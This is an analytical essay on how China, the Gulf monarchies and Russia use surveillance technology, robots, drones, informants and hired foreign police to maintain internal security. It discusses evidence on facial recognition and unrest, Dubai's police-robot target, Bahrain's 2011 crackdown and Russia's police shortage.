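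Grid attendants work more openly. Under "grid management", which began in Beijing about two decades ago, officials divide an area into units of roughly 1,000 people, or 300 households. An attendant patrols each unit and reports problems with safety, traffic, sanitation or "social stability" through a phone app. At that ratio, China would have about 1.4 million attendants. Pei thinks the system works less well in practice than on paper, because local governments have to pay the attendants and struggle to combine their reports.

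Pei also thinks that people exaggerate what the technology can do. A mask or hat makes facial recognition much harder, he says, and aluminium foil stops police from tracking a phone. Informants are harder to avoid, because people don't know which of their colleagues is one. But Pei also says that police in Shanghai will know where a traveller from Beijing is as soon as the traveller's phone is on. To evade the whole system, a person would have to defeat every sensor at once for an entire day, and few people at a spontaneous protest will have prepared for that.

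Pei estimates that surveillance programmes cover only 0.76 to 0.91 percent of the population, or about 11 to 13 million people, so there may be more informants than targets. He expects the system to come under great strain if the share of potential threats rises from 1 to 2 percent, for example because many more people lose their jobs.

Pei's evidence is limited on this question because yearbooks record an organisation's size better than its usefulness, and 15 million informants could contribute less than a few thousand well-placed cameras. Pei told China Leadership Monitor that scholars still have a lot to learn about how the high-tech and labour-intensive parts of the system fit together.

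### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) counts 9,267 events of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, using GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. It also identifies about 28,000 contracts in which police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies, out of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

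When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events in a quarter, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and much more just after it, so police seem to have been reacting to it.

It is harder to establish whether the purchases work. Places that expect trouble buy more equipment, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. The economists used the weather to get around this. Some combinations of conditions, such as thunder and visibility, help predict whether a place will have unrest on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China. The economists tested whether weather that favours unrest had a smaller effect where police had already bought more facial recognition.

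A one-standard-deviation increase in police facial recognition cut the effect of weather on protests by about a quarter. The reduction was about half where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone had no such effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect either, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects well-run local government.

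These tests are careful but leave room for doubt. The weather is close to random, but police decisions to buy facial recognition are not, so a force that bought it may have improved in other ways at the same time. The economists did find nearly the same result after taking past police hiring into account. The one-quarter estimate is also imprecise. It is statistically significant at the 5 percent level in two of the four versions, and only at the 10 percent level in the others. Protests make up just a quarter of the recorded events. The rest are demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott, though the results were similar for each type. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

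They also found that police departments hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits took desk jobs instead of patrol jobs. This is the best evidence that technology is replacing officers in Chinese policing. It is stronger than the Hangzhou police's claims for their traffic robots because it covers many departments and doesn't come from a publicity office. But facial recognition replaces only the work of watching, and a department that replaces patrol officers with analysts may have fewer people to send when a crowd gathers. The finding also covers only police recruits, so it doesn't show whether local governments need fewer informants or grid workers.

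### The protests of November 2022

The 2022 protests against China's Covid rules were a harder test than anything in the economists' data. On 24 November a fire in a high-rise in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese believed lockdown measures were partly to blame. Thousands protested in several cities, some holding up blank sheets of paper. Weber calls the protests the largest against the government since 1989.

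The largest protests took place in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres from the fire, although surveillance should have had a good chance of preventing them there. The authorities had also been warned six weeks earlier, when somebody hung banners from a Beijing bridge demanding elections, an end to lockdowns and Xi Jinping's removal.

Pei says the protests surprised the leadership partly because they began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing. He thinks a government has about 24 hours to act before people elsewhere copy a protest. He also says the system watches known threats and cannot foresee unknown ones. That limit probably mattered too, since many of the people in the streets had presumably never been on a list.

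Afterwards the cameras and phone data proved much more useful. ASPI reports that police traced even protesters who had covered their faces and had no contact with officers, then visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. Pei's advice about masks was therefore not enough to protect them.

The visits may have prevented further protests, but the government also removed the main grievance by dropping most of its Covid restrictions in December, so the two effects cannot be separated. The extensive surveillance network failed to stop a sudden national protest, but afterwards made it easy to punish or frighten the people who had joined.

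This is compatible with *AI-tocracy*. Facial recognition could make small local disputes less common, because people know that police can find them later. It could still fail to deter people when millions share a grievance at once, because someone in a large, angry crowd may reasonably believe that police will not visit everybody.

The authorities had another surprise in 2024, this time from a crowd with no grievance. Students in Henan province began cycling 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng to eat dumplings, and eventually tens of thousands took part. Officials could watch the rides for weeks with cameras and drones, but they misjudged what they saw. They let the rides continue until early November, then abruptly shut them down when bicycles clogged the highway. Better crowd alarms of the kind Zhangjiang ordered would have detected the cyclists sooner, but someone would still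 have had to decide whether they were a threat.

### Why the Party might keep its staff

China has automated surveillance far more than other parts of internal security. Software identifies people, follows them across a city and flags events for officers to review. China has also automated decisions in narrow cases, such as censoring a message or blocking the purchase of a train ticket, and in Xinjiang, lists generated by software have shaped decisions to detain people. Almost all work that involves physical contact with people still needs an officer.

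The Party has reasons to keep relying on people. Informants can report what a congregation says in a private flat, which cameras can't capture. Weber agrees with Pei that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door.

Divided security services also protect the leadership. Pei argues that China's system uses so much labour partly because the Party keeps several rival security and intelligence organs, so that it never depends on one agency or source of information. Merging their work into a single automated platform would save money and reduce the risk that many officers refuse orders, but it would give great power to the few administrators who ran it, and they might refuse orders themselves.

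Weber thinks the Party nevertheless wants far fewer people. Local officials hide riots and exaggerate successes, and a direct feed from the streets lets leaders see what is happening without relying on them. But the feed is also a reason to add cameras without dismissing anyone, because Beijing can use it to check whether its police are obeying. That could loosen the loyalty constraint even if the number of enforcers never fell. Weber sees a political risk, since citizens who believe Beijing can see everything may ask why it does nothing about their complaints.

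Local governments fund 85 percent of the domestic security budget, Pei says, and many are short of cash. He expects them to cut technology first, since cameras need constant cleaning, repairs and upgrades. A weak economy would also create more discontented people to watch, and informants would want more pay. In a long slump the Party might therefore depend more on its police and informants, when local governments were least able to pay them.

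## The Gulf monarchies: money, few citizens and hired foreign police

Unlike China's indebted local governments, the Gulf monarchies can afford almost any machine on sale, but they have few citizens to put in uniform, and many of those citizens can find easier jobs. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the most useful case because Dubai, one of its seven emirates, set a public target for robot police.

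Neither the UAE nor Qatar publishes how many of its residents are citizens. *National and Foreign Populations in GCC Countries* (De Bel-Air, 2025) estimates that foreigners made up 87 percent of the UAE's residents and 88 percent of Qatar's in 2022. GLMM's *GCC* (2026), a set of population figures from a research programme on Gulf migration, puts the UAE's population at 11.3 million in mid-2024. If the 2022 shares still held then, the UAE had about 1.5 million citizens and Qatar fewer than 400,000.

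| | Residents, mid-2024 | Citizens | State investment funds | Funds per citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 11.3 million | about 1.5 million | over $1.5 trillion | about $1 million |
| Qatar | 3.1 million | about 0.4 million | about $500 billion | over $1 million |
| Saudi Arabia | 35.3 million | 19.6 million | about $900 billion | about $46,000 |
| Bahrain | 1.6 million | 0.7 million | under $20 billion | about $25,000 |

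The fund values are rounded outside estimates and exclude other state assets such as oil reserves, but they still show that Bahrain and Saudi Arabia are in a different position from the other two.

Security spending is harder to see. Outside estimates put Saudi military spending at about $80 billion a year, and the UAE publishes no comparable figure. The UAE is more open about AI. Abu Dhabi and American partners, including OpenAI, are building a data-centre campus that they plan to expand to five gigawatts. That is far more computing than a police force would need to analyse its camera footage, but it does not give the police machines that can physically stop a person.

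### Dubai's target of 25 percent

In May 2017 Dubai Police prepared to launch a robot officer and said they hoped robots would make up 25 percent of the force by 2030. Ward's *Dubai is introducing robotic policemen* describes the machine as a modified REEM, made by the Spanish company PAL Robotics. It could send video to a command centre, pass on reports of crimes, settle fines, recognise faces and speak nine languages, and it would work mostly in malls and at tourist attractions. The police planned to use robots as receptionists in police stations next. Brigadier Khalid Nasser Alrazooqi told CNN that they eventually wanted a robot that could work as a normal police officer.

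The target is ambiguous. Dubai's force is commonly said to have about 17,000 people. Replacing a quarter of them would take about 4,250 robots, while keeping everybody and adding robots until they made up a quarter of the total would take about 5,700.

The only recent official count of police robots is a count of office software. In September 2026 the Dubai police said they had deployed 36 "RPA robots", which Khaleej Times' *Dubai Police deploys 36 robots, plans to expand AI use further* (2026) describes as software that performs repetitive tasks. Gulf News reported that the force's commander, reviewing the project, said advanced technology and human expertise need to work together.

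The Smart Police Stations come closer to replacing people. Dubai has 33 of them, open around the clock with no staff on site, and they offer 32 services, such as reporting a crime or a bounced cheque and requesting a certificate. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dubai Police Expands 24/7 Smart Services Via Automated Police Stations*, an investigating officer guides a visitor through reporting a crime over live video and sends a statement to sign electronically. The stations replace front-desk staff, whose job Dubai wanted robot receptionists to do, but people still take the reports and investigate the crimes.

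The DPR2 is the nearest thing to a robot officer on patrol. It is a driverless four-wheeled electric vehicle that Dubai Police developed with the local company Micropolis, mainly for residential neighbourhoods. The police presented an upgraded version at the World Police Summit in Dubai in November 2026. Ali (2026), in *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles*, reports that it recognises wanted faces and number plates, and that it can detect fights, thefts and people carrying blades. It also records traffic violations. The vehicle monitors its surroundings autonomously but cannot use force. When it detects a suspected crime, it alerts the police operations room, and officers decide what to do and go to the scene.

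A police lieutenant made these claims at an exhibition stand and did not give an error rate. Errors would matter because a person carrying a knife in a residential street may have just bought it for their kitchen.

The police have not said how many DPR2s are on patrol, but Micropolis reported revenue of only 59,044 dirhams (about $16,000) for the first half of 2025, too little for it to have been delivering a fleet to anyone. It lost about $6 million in 2024 and ended that year with assets of $2.7 million, according to edgar.tools' *Micropolis AI Robotics*, a summary of its filings with the American financial regulator. Dubai may have bought more vehicles since mid-2025, but it would need thousands to reach its target.

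Drones probably do more everyday police work than the DPR2. Dubai's Drone Box system launches them automatically from fixed stations around the city, and they send live video to the command centre within a few minutes of an incident. The network responds to 999 emergency calls and covers half of the city's urban area, according to Gulf News' *Dubai Police unveils smart traffic systems, AI and robotic patrols* (2026). But the drones only show the scene, and Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Police Wins Global First Place for Most Innovative Project* describes the system as support for patrols in the field. Officers still handle the emergencies themselves, and a new AI map picks the quickest route for their cars. Gazeta News' *Polícia de Dubai mostra robô de patrulha e mapa com IA* (2026) reports that the police aim to reach emergencies within three minutes.

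Dubai will almost certainly miss the target if a robot has to do a substantial part of an officer's job. The police could announce success at any time if they count software, because nothing limits how many programs they call robots. Deloitte consultants interviewed for Khaleej Times' *AI powers the next generation of policing and public safety* (2026) said robotics was still at an early stage and officers should keep responsibility for final decisions. Deloitte advises governments on such projects, so it had little reason to play down the technology.

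### Hiring enforcers abroad

The Gulf states already make up for their shortage of manpower by hiring foreigners. In *Foreign Contract Soldiers in the Gulf* (2020), the political scientist Zoltan Barany explains why this suits their rulers. Foreign soldiers generally have no political interests in the country and seldom join attempts to overthrow the government. They tend to have no ties to the local population, so a ruler can use them against citizens with more confidence. They are also relatively cheap, a government can dismiss them without political trouble, and no local family complains when they die.

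Hiring foreign police loosens the loyalty constraint without any machines. In the formula from the first section, a ruler still needs the same number of enforcers, but each one is less likely to defect when ordered to attack a crowd.

No public statistics cover these soldiers, so Barany relies on more than 150 interviews. He estimates that contract soldiers make up as much as 85 percent of Qatar's armed forces, excluding officers and conscripts, and that at least 70 percent of enlisted men in the UAE come from Oman and Yemen. Saudi Arabia has a larger population and uses a smaller share of foreigners. These figures are for armies, and the share in police forces may differ.

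Gulf rulers do not trust foreigners with every security job. Officers are nearly always citizens, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait admit only citizens to their National Guards. Foreign privates may be unlikely to mutiny out of sympathy for protesters, but their citizen officers could still refuse an order, as Xu Qinxian did.

### Bahrain in 2011

The Arab Spring tested this arrangement in Bahrain, where the Sunni Al Khalifa family rules a country whose citizens are mostly Shia. Protests began on 14 February 2011, and demonstrators occupied a roundabout in the capital, Manama. Security forces cleared it on 17 February, but the protesters came back. On 15 March the king declared a state of emergency, and the next day security forces cleared the roundabout again.

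The king later appointed a commission of international lawyers to investigate. The *Report of the Bahrain Independent Commission of Inquiry* (Bassiouni, Rodley and colleagues, 2011) found that the Public Security Forces, which belong to the interior ministry and include the riot police, led both operations. Most had shields, batons, tear gas and shotguns. The army assisted in the first operation and oversaw the second. The National Guard, about 1,200 strong, mainly guarded buildings, though one brigade protected the rear during the second operation. The commission attributed 13 civilian deaths to the security forces and five more to torture.

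Many of these enforcers were foreign. According to Barany, the government mostly used Pakistani personnel against the protesters. Assafir Al-Arabi's *Outsourcing Its Security, Gulf Shows Fear of Public* (2012) reports that Pakistanis made up most of the police, while the army relied on Yemenis and Syrians and the National Guard on Moroccans and Punjabis. Protesters chanted at the police in Urdu because they knew the officers did not speak Arabic. The crowd in Manama had much less chance of persuading anyone than the people of Beijing did on 20 May 1989, when they could plead with soldiers in a shared language.

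Bahrain also hired more foreigners during the crisis. In March, Pakistani newspapers advertised an "urgent requirement" for men to join the Bahraini National Guard, including anti-riot instructors and retired military police. Al Jazeera's *Pakistani troops aid Bahrain's crackdown* (2011) cites sources who said at least 2,500 former servicemen arrived over the next two months, increasing the size of the guard and the riot police by as much as half. The recruiter was an arm of the Fauji Foundation, a conglomerate with close ties to Pakistan's army. The Express Tribune's *Bahrain commission report* notes that Pakistan's government said it was not sending these men and that they went as individuals.

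Al Jazeera and The National Interest's *The New Bahrain-Pakistan Alliance* both place the National Guard at the front of the crackdown, which conflicts with the commission's account. The commission's account is probably the better one. The commission relied partly on what Bahraini agencies told it, but it also documented torture by those agencies, so it does not seem to have been protecting them. The security forces cleared the roundabout for the second time in mid-March, when the new recruitment had barely started, so the foreigners who helped most that day were already on the payroll. The new recruits helped the government keep control afterwards.

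The Al Khalifa family stayed in power, while the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt fell that winter after their armies declined to save them. Foreign police were one reason. Another was that Saudi and Emirati forces entered Bahrain in March to support the government, and would have been available even if local units had wavered. It is still striking that so unpopular a government faced no large defection.

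Hired loyalty has limits, however. Lutfi reports in *The Baloch Network behind Bahrain's Regime Stability* that newly recruited Pakistanis organised a protest for better wages, and that the army put more than 400 of them on a flight home. Barany, apparently describing the same episode, says Bahrain dismissed and deported 180 Pakistanis in March 2013 for breaking disciplinary rules. On Lutfi's account, the men objected to their pay, not their orders, and a rich government can easily settle that kind of dispute.

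Afterwards, senior officers asked long-serving foreign soldiers to recommend replacements. Many of these soldiers were Baloch, an ethnic group whose homeland spans Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan. Baloch have served the Al Khalifa family since the 1920s. Some of the most important recruiters worked as chauffeurs, gardeners or cooks in senior officers' homes. The recruiters could find men in several countries, so no single foreign government could cut off the supply. When a civil war in Pakistan restricted recruitment there in the 1970s, Bahrain hired Baloch from elsewhere.

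Hiring foreigners also created new grievances. Bahrain gave citizenship to many Sunni recruits, and Shia citizens saw this as an attempt to change the country's sectarian balance. Anger at the police grew to include other migrants, and the commission found that demonstrators had killed two South Asian workers. It recommended that Bahrain urgently recruit people from all its communities into the security forces. That would be fairer, but from the ruling family's point of view it would bring back officers with relatives among the protesters.

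### Cheaper, more loyal or only more modern?

Machines could keep watch for less money than foreign guards. Suppose a recruit costs $12,000 a year, including housing. This figure is invented, since Gulf governments publish little about what they pay. Staffing one post around the clock takes three and a half people on 48-hour weeks, which costs $42,000 a year. A Chinese humanoid costs roughly $40,000 to $70,000 at the average prices mentioned earlier, so it would pay for itself within two years if it could do the whole job. A fixed camera would keep watch for much less. But somebody has to respond when a camera or robot raises an alert, and the savings shrink if the government has to keep a guard nearby.

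People are better than robots at using force, because no police robot known to be in service can clear a crowd from a roundabout. Bahrain recruited about 2,500 experienced men in two months. A Chinese factory could perhaps ship as many humanoid robots in the same time, but they would have been little use against the crowd in Manama.

Machines and hired foreigners are more closely matched on loyalty. A machine does not need citizenship or have a family in the country, but Gulf police depend on foreign suppliers for much of their equipment. Dubai's newest drone stations come from DJI, a Chinese company, and the UAE's large AI projects run on American chips, whose sale Washington could block. A government that hires from several countries can replace one group of men with another, as Bahrain did, but a police force that has built its network around one company's equipment would struggle to replace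 it during a crisis. One attack on a network could also stop every machine at once, whereas Pakistanis, Yemenis and Moroccans in separate forces are unlikely to mutiny at the same time.

Local manufacturing could reduce this risk, but Micropolis is too small to provide it. In March 2026 it announced a contract of about $9.3 million to develop police, border and farm vehicles for African markets (Micropolis 2026). The deal is worth far more than the company's 2025 sales, but it pays for three new models, not a fleet.

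EDGE, Abu Dhabi's state-owned arms group, is a more serious manufacturer. It makes drones and guided weapons, and it has bought control of Milrem Robotics, an Estonian maker of unmanned ground vehicles, and Condor, a Brazilian maker of tear gas and rubber bullets. EDGE therefore has the parts of a crowd-control robot within its own companies. There is no public evidence that it has built one for the police, so an order from the interior ministry would be an important sign.

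The 2026 war with Iran gave the Gulf states another reason to consider where they place police equipment. Drone stations and command centres are at fixed sites, and Dubai is within easy range of Iranian missiles and drones. Patrol vehicles are harder to hit, but they still depend on the control room. Interference with satellite navigation, which disrupted ships in the Gulf during the fighting between Israel and Iran in 2025, could also affect police drones. Foreign guards with radios are less vulnerable to these threats, but they can leave the country if the war frightens them.

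The war's effect on police budgets is unclear. Air defence is a higher priority for new money than patrol robots, but a government that fears sabotage may also want more surveillance at home. Dubai's police, at least, were still exhibiting new robots and adding equipment to their drone network in November 2026.

For now, the machines mostly make Dubai's police look modern. In 2026 the force showed its vehicles at a security exhibition in Abu Dhabi, and then at two events in Dubai in a single week of November. Gulf News' *Dubai Police unveil AI patrols, smart security at ISNR 2026* (2026) describes another self-driving patrol car at the Abu Dhabi exhibition. At one of the Dubai events, the robots shared the stand with a Ferrari that the police use to patrol tourist areas. Dubai depends partly on tourism and foreign investment, so a modern image benefits the city even if the robots lead to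 no arrests.

### Money without need, and need without money

The UAE and Qatar can afford a much harsher security system but have little immediate need for one. Lutfi argues that oil-rich rulers such as those of Abu Dhabi and Qatar keep their small citizen populations content by sharing wealth with them. Foreign residents have far less protection, because the government can expel them. De Bel-Air notes that the number of foreigners in the Gulf fell by 4 percent between 2017 and 2018, after several states carried out deportation campaigns and raised work and residency fees. A government that can deport troublesome workers does not need robots to control them, but it does need to find them, and Dubai's cameras can help.

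Bahrain has a need for automated internal security but lacks the money, and its foreign police have already kept the ruling family in power through one uprising.

Saudi Arabia is the most interesting of the four for the later stages of automation. With almost 20 million citizens, it cannot pay each of them as generously as Qatar can, and it could not easily hire enough foreigners to control a national uprising. Al Jazeera reported that in 2011, when unrest in Bahrain raised fears of protests in Saudi Arabia, Prince Bandar bin Sultan, the head of the Saudi National Security Council, made two quiet trips to Pakistan to seek support in case they happened. An extra 2,500 men made a large difference in Bahrain, with its roughly 1.5 million residents, but Saudi Arabia would need about 25 times as many to match that number per resident. If machines that can control crowds come on the market, the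 Saudi government would have the money to buy them and a reason to prefer them to recruits.

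## Russia: a drone industry at war and a police force short of officers

Russia makes its own armed drones in large numbers, uses them daily against Ukraine, and has probably sent some into combat with no operator. Its interior minister says his ministry is 212,000 people short. The drones go to the front, and the government has so far used people to fill the gaps at home, though having both drones and vacancies makes Russia look like an early candidate for automating internal security.

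### Drones with and without operators

Russia launched 653 Shahed-type attack drones on one night in December 2025, according to a Ukrainian Air Force count reported in *End to war 'depends on Russia's commitment to peace,' Ukraine, US agree* (York, 2025). These long-range weapons fly to a target and explode. Iran supplied the first ones and helped Russia make its own version.

Cheaper drones cover shorter distances. Bondar (2026) describes the Molniya, a plane-shaped drone made of foam and plywood, in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS. Volunteers first built the drone in garages, and the state then paid for mass production. The basic model cost about $300, and Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of a later version in September 2025. An operator picks the target, and simple software keeps the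 drone on course if jamming cuts the link.

Bondar concludes that the V2U, a small attack drone with a range of 40 to 60 kilometres, is probably a fully autonomous weapon. The best evidence is that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no means of communication. Those intercepted in June and July had contained modems for the mobile phone network, which could have linked them to an operator. The V2U also carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI inside machines, and reportedly a trained image-recognition program that picks out vehicles, infrastructure and people. A drone with no link cannot take orders in flight, so either someone chose its target before launch or its software chooses one on the way.

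Bondar's evidence that the software chooses targets includes a reported attack in May 2025, in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. This happened before the modems disappeared, so if those drones had modems like the ones intercepted in June and July, an operator could have redirected them. The lack of modems in later V2Us is strong evidence that nobody controlled those drones in flight, but the May attack is weaker evidence that the software chooses targets. Much of the information comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, which has reason to stress the danger.

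A drone without an operator is hard to jam and removes one person who might refuse to attack. But nobody can call it back, and software that recognises a person cannot tell a rioter from a bystander or a police officer, so the V2U would suit a government willing to kill anyone who happened to be in a square.

For anything less, Russia would need machines that block, push or hold people, and it is much weaker at making those. According to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*, ground robots remain at an early stage in Russia and elsewhere. The Russian army mainly uses them to carry supplies and support combat troops, for example by laying and clearing mines.

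### Foreign chips and scarce engineers

Sanctions have slowed Russia's drone makers but not stopped them. Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a database of parts from recovered Russian weapons, in which Bondar found 705 drone sensors, processors and memory parts that could support AI. American companies made about 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of all the parts. The count includes every processor that could in theory run AI, so a weak chip counts as much as an Nvidia Jetson. It also assigns parts to countries by the maker's headquarters, not by where they were manufactured.

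Russia depends on China more than that 9 percent suggests. The V2U's motors and batteries are Chinese, and its Nvidia computer sits on a Chinese circuit board. Since 2022, China and Hong Kong have become the main route for Western chips entering Russia. Beijing could therefore badly hurt Russian drone production by closing that route, even though American companies designed most of the chips.

Sanctions hurt Kronshtadt, a weaker company that makes the Orion, a large reconnaissance and strike drone. In 2021 it began promoting swarms that one operator could direct, but Bondar found no evidence that it ever fielded a swarm. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy, since it had lost a major investor, its debts were growing and its subcontractors were suing it. Sanctions were only one cause, as Kronshtadt also relied heavily on government contracts and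 promised more than it could build.

Engineers are scarce too, because the war has driven many technical workers abroad. The government wants universities to produce 15,500 AI specialists a year by 2030, up from about 3,000 in 2022. Until then, a programme to build police robots would compete with weapons makers for the same people and chips, and weapons makers would presumably get priority in wartime.

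Software is less of an obstacle. Russian developers adapt freely downloadable models from American, European and Chinese companies, and these are probably good enough for analysing police footage. ZALA Aero, one of the more successful drone makers, appears to use the same image-analysis software in its military drones as in those it sells for inspecting pipelines and spotting fires. A company like that could supply the police with surveillance drones without a separate development programme.

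### How short the police are

Interior Minister Vladimir Kolokoltsev said his ministry, which runs the police, was short of 212,000 officers in 2025. During the year 80,000 left and 58,000 joined, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Calls for Ukraine War Veterans to Fill Russia's Police Staffing Shortages* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that Kolokoltsev told a parliamentary committee that staff were working "beyond the limit of what is possible".

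The shortage grew quickly during the war. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *War Against Ukraine Leaving Russian Police State Without Enough Police* cites a study by the Russian data journalism site To Be Precise, which counted beat officers, each responsible for a neighbourhood. Their number fell from 44,000 in 2017 to just under 40,000 in 2022 and 30,000 by October 2025. Pay in the army and in weapons factories rose rapidly after the invasion, but police pay did not. Figures for the whole ministry come from The Moscow Times' *'Officers Are Resigning Every Day'*, and the latest figure for patrol units comes from the news site Lenta.ru (2026).

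| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Beat officers in post | just under 40,000 (2022) | 30,000 (October 2025) |
| Authorised posts, whole ministry | 922,000 (2023) | 938,000 (2025) |
| Vacancies, whole ministry | 172,000 (announced March 2025) | 212,000 (2025) |
| Patrol posts vacant | 31 percent (announced March 2025) | 40 percent (announced March 2026) |

About 23 percent of posts in Russia's interior ministry are vacant. Eurasia Daily Monitor says more than a third of police posts are vacant, but that figure covers only beat officers. The ministry's vacancies rose by 40,000 in 2025, although it lost only 22,000 more officers than it hired. Most of the difference is probably due to a presidential decree that added 16,000 authorised posts.

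Russia also started with an unusually large police force. The Moscow Times gives 643 Interior Ministry officers per 100,000 residents in 2024, compared with an average of about 335 in the European Union and 256 in the United States. The Russian figure seems to include vacancies, because 938,000 posts in a country of about 146 million people comes to almost exactly 643 per 100,000. Without vacancies, Russia has about 500 officers per 100,000, still nearly twice the American rate.

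Officers are also cheap, with an average salary in 2025 of just over 50,000 rubles a month, or about $7,900 a year. At the prices mentioned earlier, a Chinese humanoid would cost five to nine years of that salary, and it could not do the job. The ministry struggles to pay even its existing staff. The Moscow Times' Russian service (2026) reported that in November 2026 Kolokoltsev asked for a law restoring the regional top-ups to police pay that existed until 2012.

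The police shortage also matters less for political control than for fighting crime. Eurasia Daily Monitor judges that it has had little effect on repression, because other agencies carry out most of it. When a distant village has no police, nobody investigates burglaries there, but the government can still send riot police to a square in Moscow.

### Veterans, office staff and tanks

The government has responded to the shortage by looking for more people. In March 2026 President Vladimir Putin asked the ministry to recruit veterans of the war in Ukraine. The ministry had just published a draft order that would let students at its colleges, human resources staff, forensic experts and others serve as police. In June the Ukrainian outlet DSnews.ua (2026), citing Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, reported a ministry order letting civilian staff patrol streets and cover beats after a short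 course. Ukraine is a poor source on Russian weakness because the two countries are at war, but the report is consistent with the draft order.

Local police have also hired people from abroad and worked with militias such as the Russian Community, whose aims often differ, at least nominally, from the Kremlin's. These measures add manpower, but they may tighten the loyalty constraint, because a militia that chooses its own causes can refuse to act.

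The main force for dealing with crowds is Rosgvardia, the National Guard, which Putin created in 2016 and which took over the riot police. It had around 370,000 personnel in 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Expands Rosgvardia's Role* (2026), though many guard buildings or do other routine work. Its director, Viktor Zolotov, used to be Putin's chief bodyguard. Rosgvardia has also taken over Grom, an Interior Ministry special forces unit, and began receiving tanks in 2025.

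Putin has a recent reason to want an armed force under someone he trusts. In June 2023 the Wagner private army, which had fought for Russia in Ukraine, mutinied and drove most of the way to Moscow, meeting little resistance on the ground. Tanks under a loyal commander would counter another mutiny more directly than patrol robots would.

In February 2026 Putin signed a decree on a separate headquarters for Rosgvardia. The Moscow Times describes this as expanding the force's role, while Shanghaisky argues in *The Evolution of the Russian National Guard* that the decree mostly formalised work the force already did. The headquarters' listed duties include using robotic systems and defending against them, so robots are at least part of Rosgvardia's official planning. But the other duties, such as searching for explosives and protecting troops from chemical weapons, look more like preparation for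 war than for protests.

Russia is raising the number of enforcers on the payroll (E in the first section's formula), while the number whose work machines can do (M) stays near zero. Putin also keeps the police, Rosgvardia and the army under separate commands, much as the Chinese Communist Party keeps rival security agencies. Shanghaisky thinks Rosgvardia could become a light infantry force that keeps domestic security firmly under Putin's control.

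### How Moscow's cameras find protesters

Cameras have probably done more than drones to help Russia control dissent. *Surveillance of the population*, published by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cites 2024 figures of more than a million cameras across Russia and about 230,000 in Moscow. A third of Moscow's cameras, roughly 77,000, were connected to facial recognition. Russia has far fewer cameras per person than China, with about one for every 146 people compared with Weber's estimate of one for every two in China.

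Nikolay Glukhin's case shows how the system works. In August 2019 he rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of his protest on Telegram and took screenshots. They identified him, collected footage from metro cameras and, about a week after the protest, arrested him in the metro. A Russian court fined him 20,000 rubles for failing to notify the authorities of his one-man demonstration.

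Glukhin took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in July 2023 that Russia had violated his right to private life and his freedom of expression. He said officers had told him that they had found him using facial recognition, but no document confirmed this because Russian law did not require police to record their use of it. The court accepted that police had used it, partly because the government did not deny it and nothing else explained how they had identified him so quickly. It concluded that they had used the technology first to identify him and then to find him as he travelled. It considered such intrusive methods especially hard to justify against a peaceful protester who endangered nobody.

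The ruling did not restrain the police. The Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, had expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia had stopped carrying out the court's new judgments. Russia's own rules are unlikely to restrain the police either. Bondar notes that a draft law on AI, published by the government in March 2026, exempts defence and security uses.

Police used similar methods after the funeral of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny on 1 March 2024. They let people attend, then detained several over the following days, reportedly after identifying them from camera footage or online videos. As with the Chinese protests of November 2022, the cameras were most useful after the crowd had dispersed. Such arrests take few officers, which may be one reason the shortage has not weakened repression much.

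A human rights lawyer told EUAA that surveillance is heaviest in big cities and in rich regions such as Tatarstan, and much lighter in poorer regions. So cameras are probably scarcest in the places that have lost their last police officer. By August 2025, St Petersburg had equipped about 50,000 of its 102,000 cameras with software meant to recognise people's ethnicity, which officials want to use to monitor gatherings of immigrants.

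### Have the police used drones or robots on crowds?

No public report shows Russian police or Rosgvardia using a drone or ground robot to disperse a crowd inside Russia. There have been several announcements and purchases of equipment that could do so, or that could watch a crowd from above:

- A Rosgvardia official said some years before the invasion that the force was developing drones to monitor rallies, according to UNIAN's *Russia to use UAVs to monitor protesters*.
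- In 2018 the force bought two vans fitted with lasers that dazzle people, as The Moscow Times' *Russia's National Guard Buys Laser-Equipped Vans to Disperse Protesters* (2018) reported.
- In November 2022 a Moscow institute announced that it would start making the Shershen, a six-rotor drone that uses sound waves too high or too low for people to hear, to drive crowds away. The Moscow Times' *Russia To Begin Mass Production of New Crowd-Dispersing Drone* (2022) said production would begin the following year.

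A Russian newspaper once boasted that officers could use armed robots against illegal protests because "kicking a robot is useless", according to The Moscow Times' *Top Russia Official Pledges to Release Full Police Arsenal on Illegal Protests*. There is no sign that officers have used them this way.

The closest case is a March 2026 exercise in the mountains of the Kola Peninsula, in the far north-west, where Rosgvardia special forces flew explosive drones with live video links against imaginary "armed saboteurs" (Staalesen 2026, *Russia’s National Guard deploys kamikaze drones in Arctic drills*). The force therefore has the drones and people who can fly them. But killing a few armed men on a mountain is a military task, so the drill is weak evidence of whether commanders would use the same weapon over a street full of civilians.

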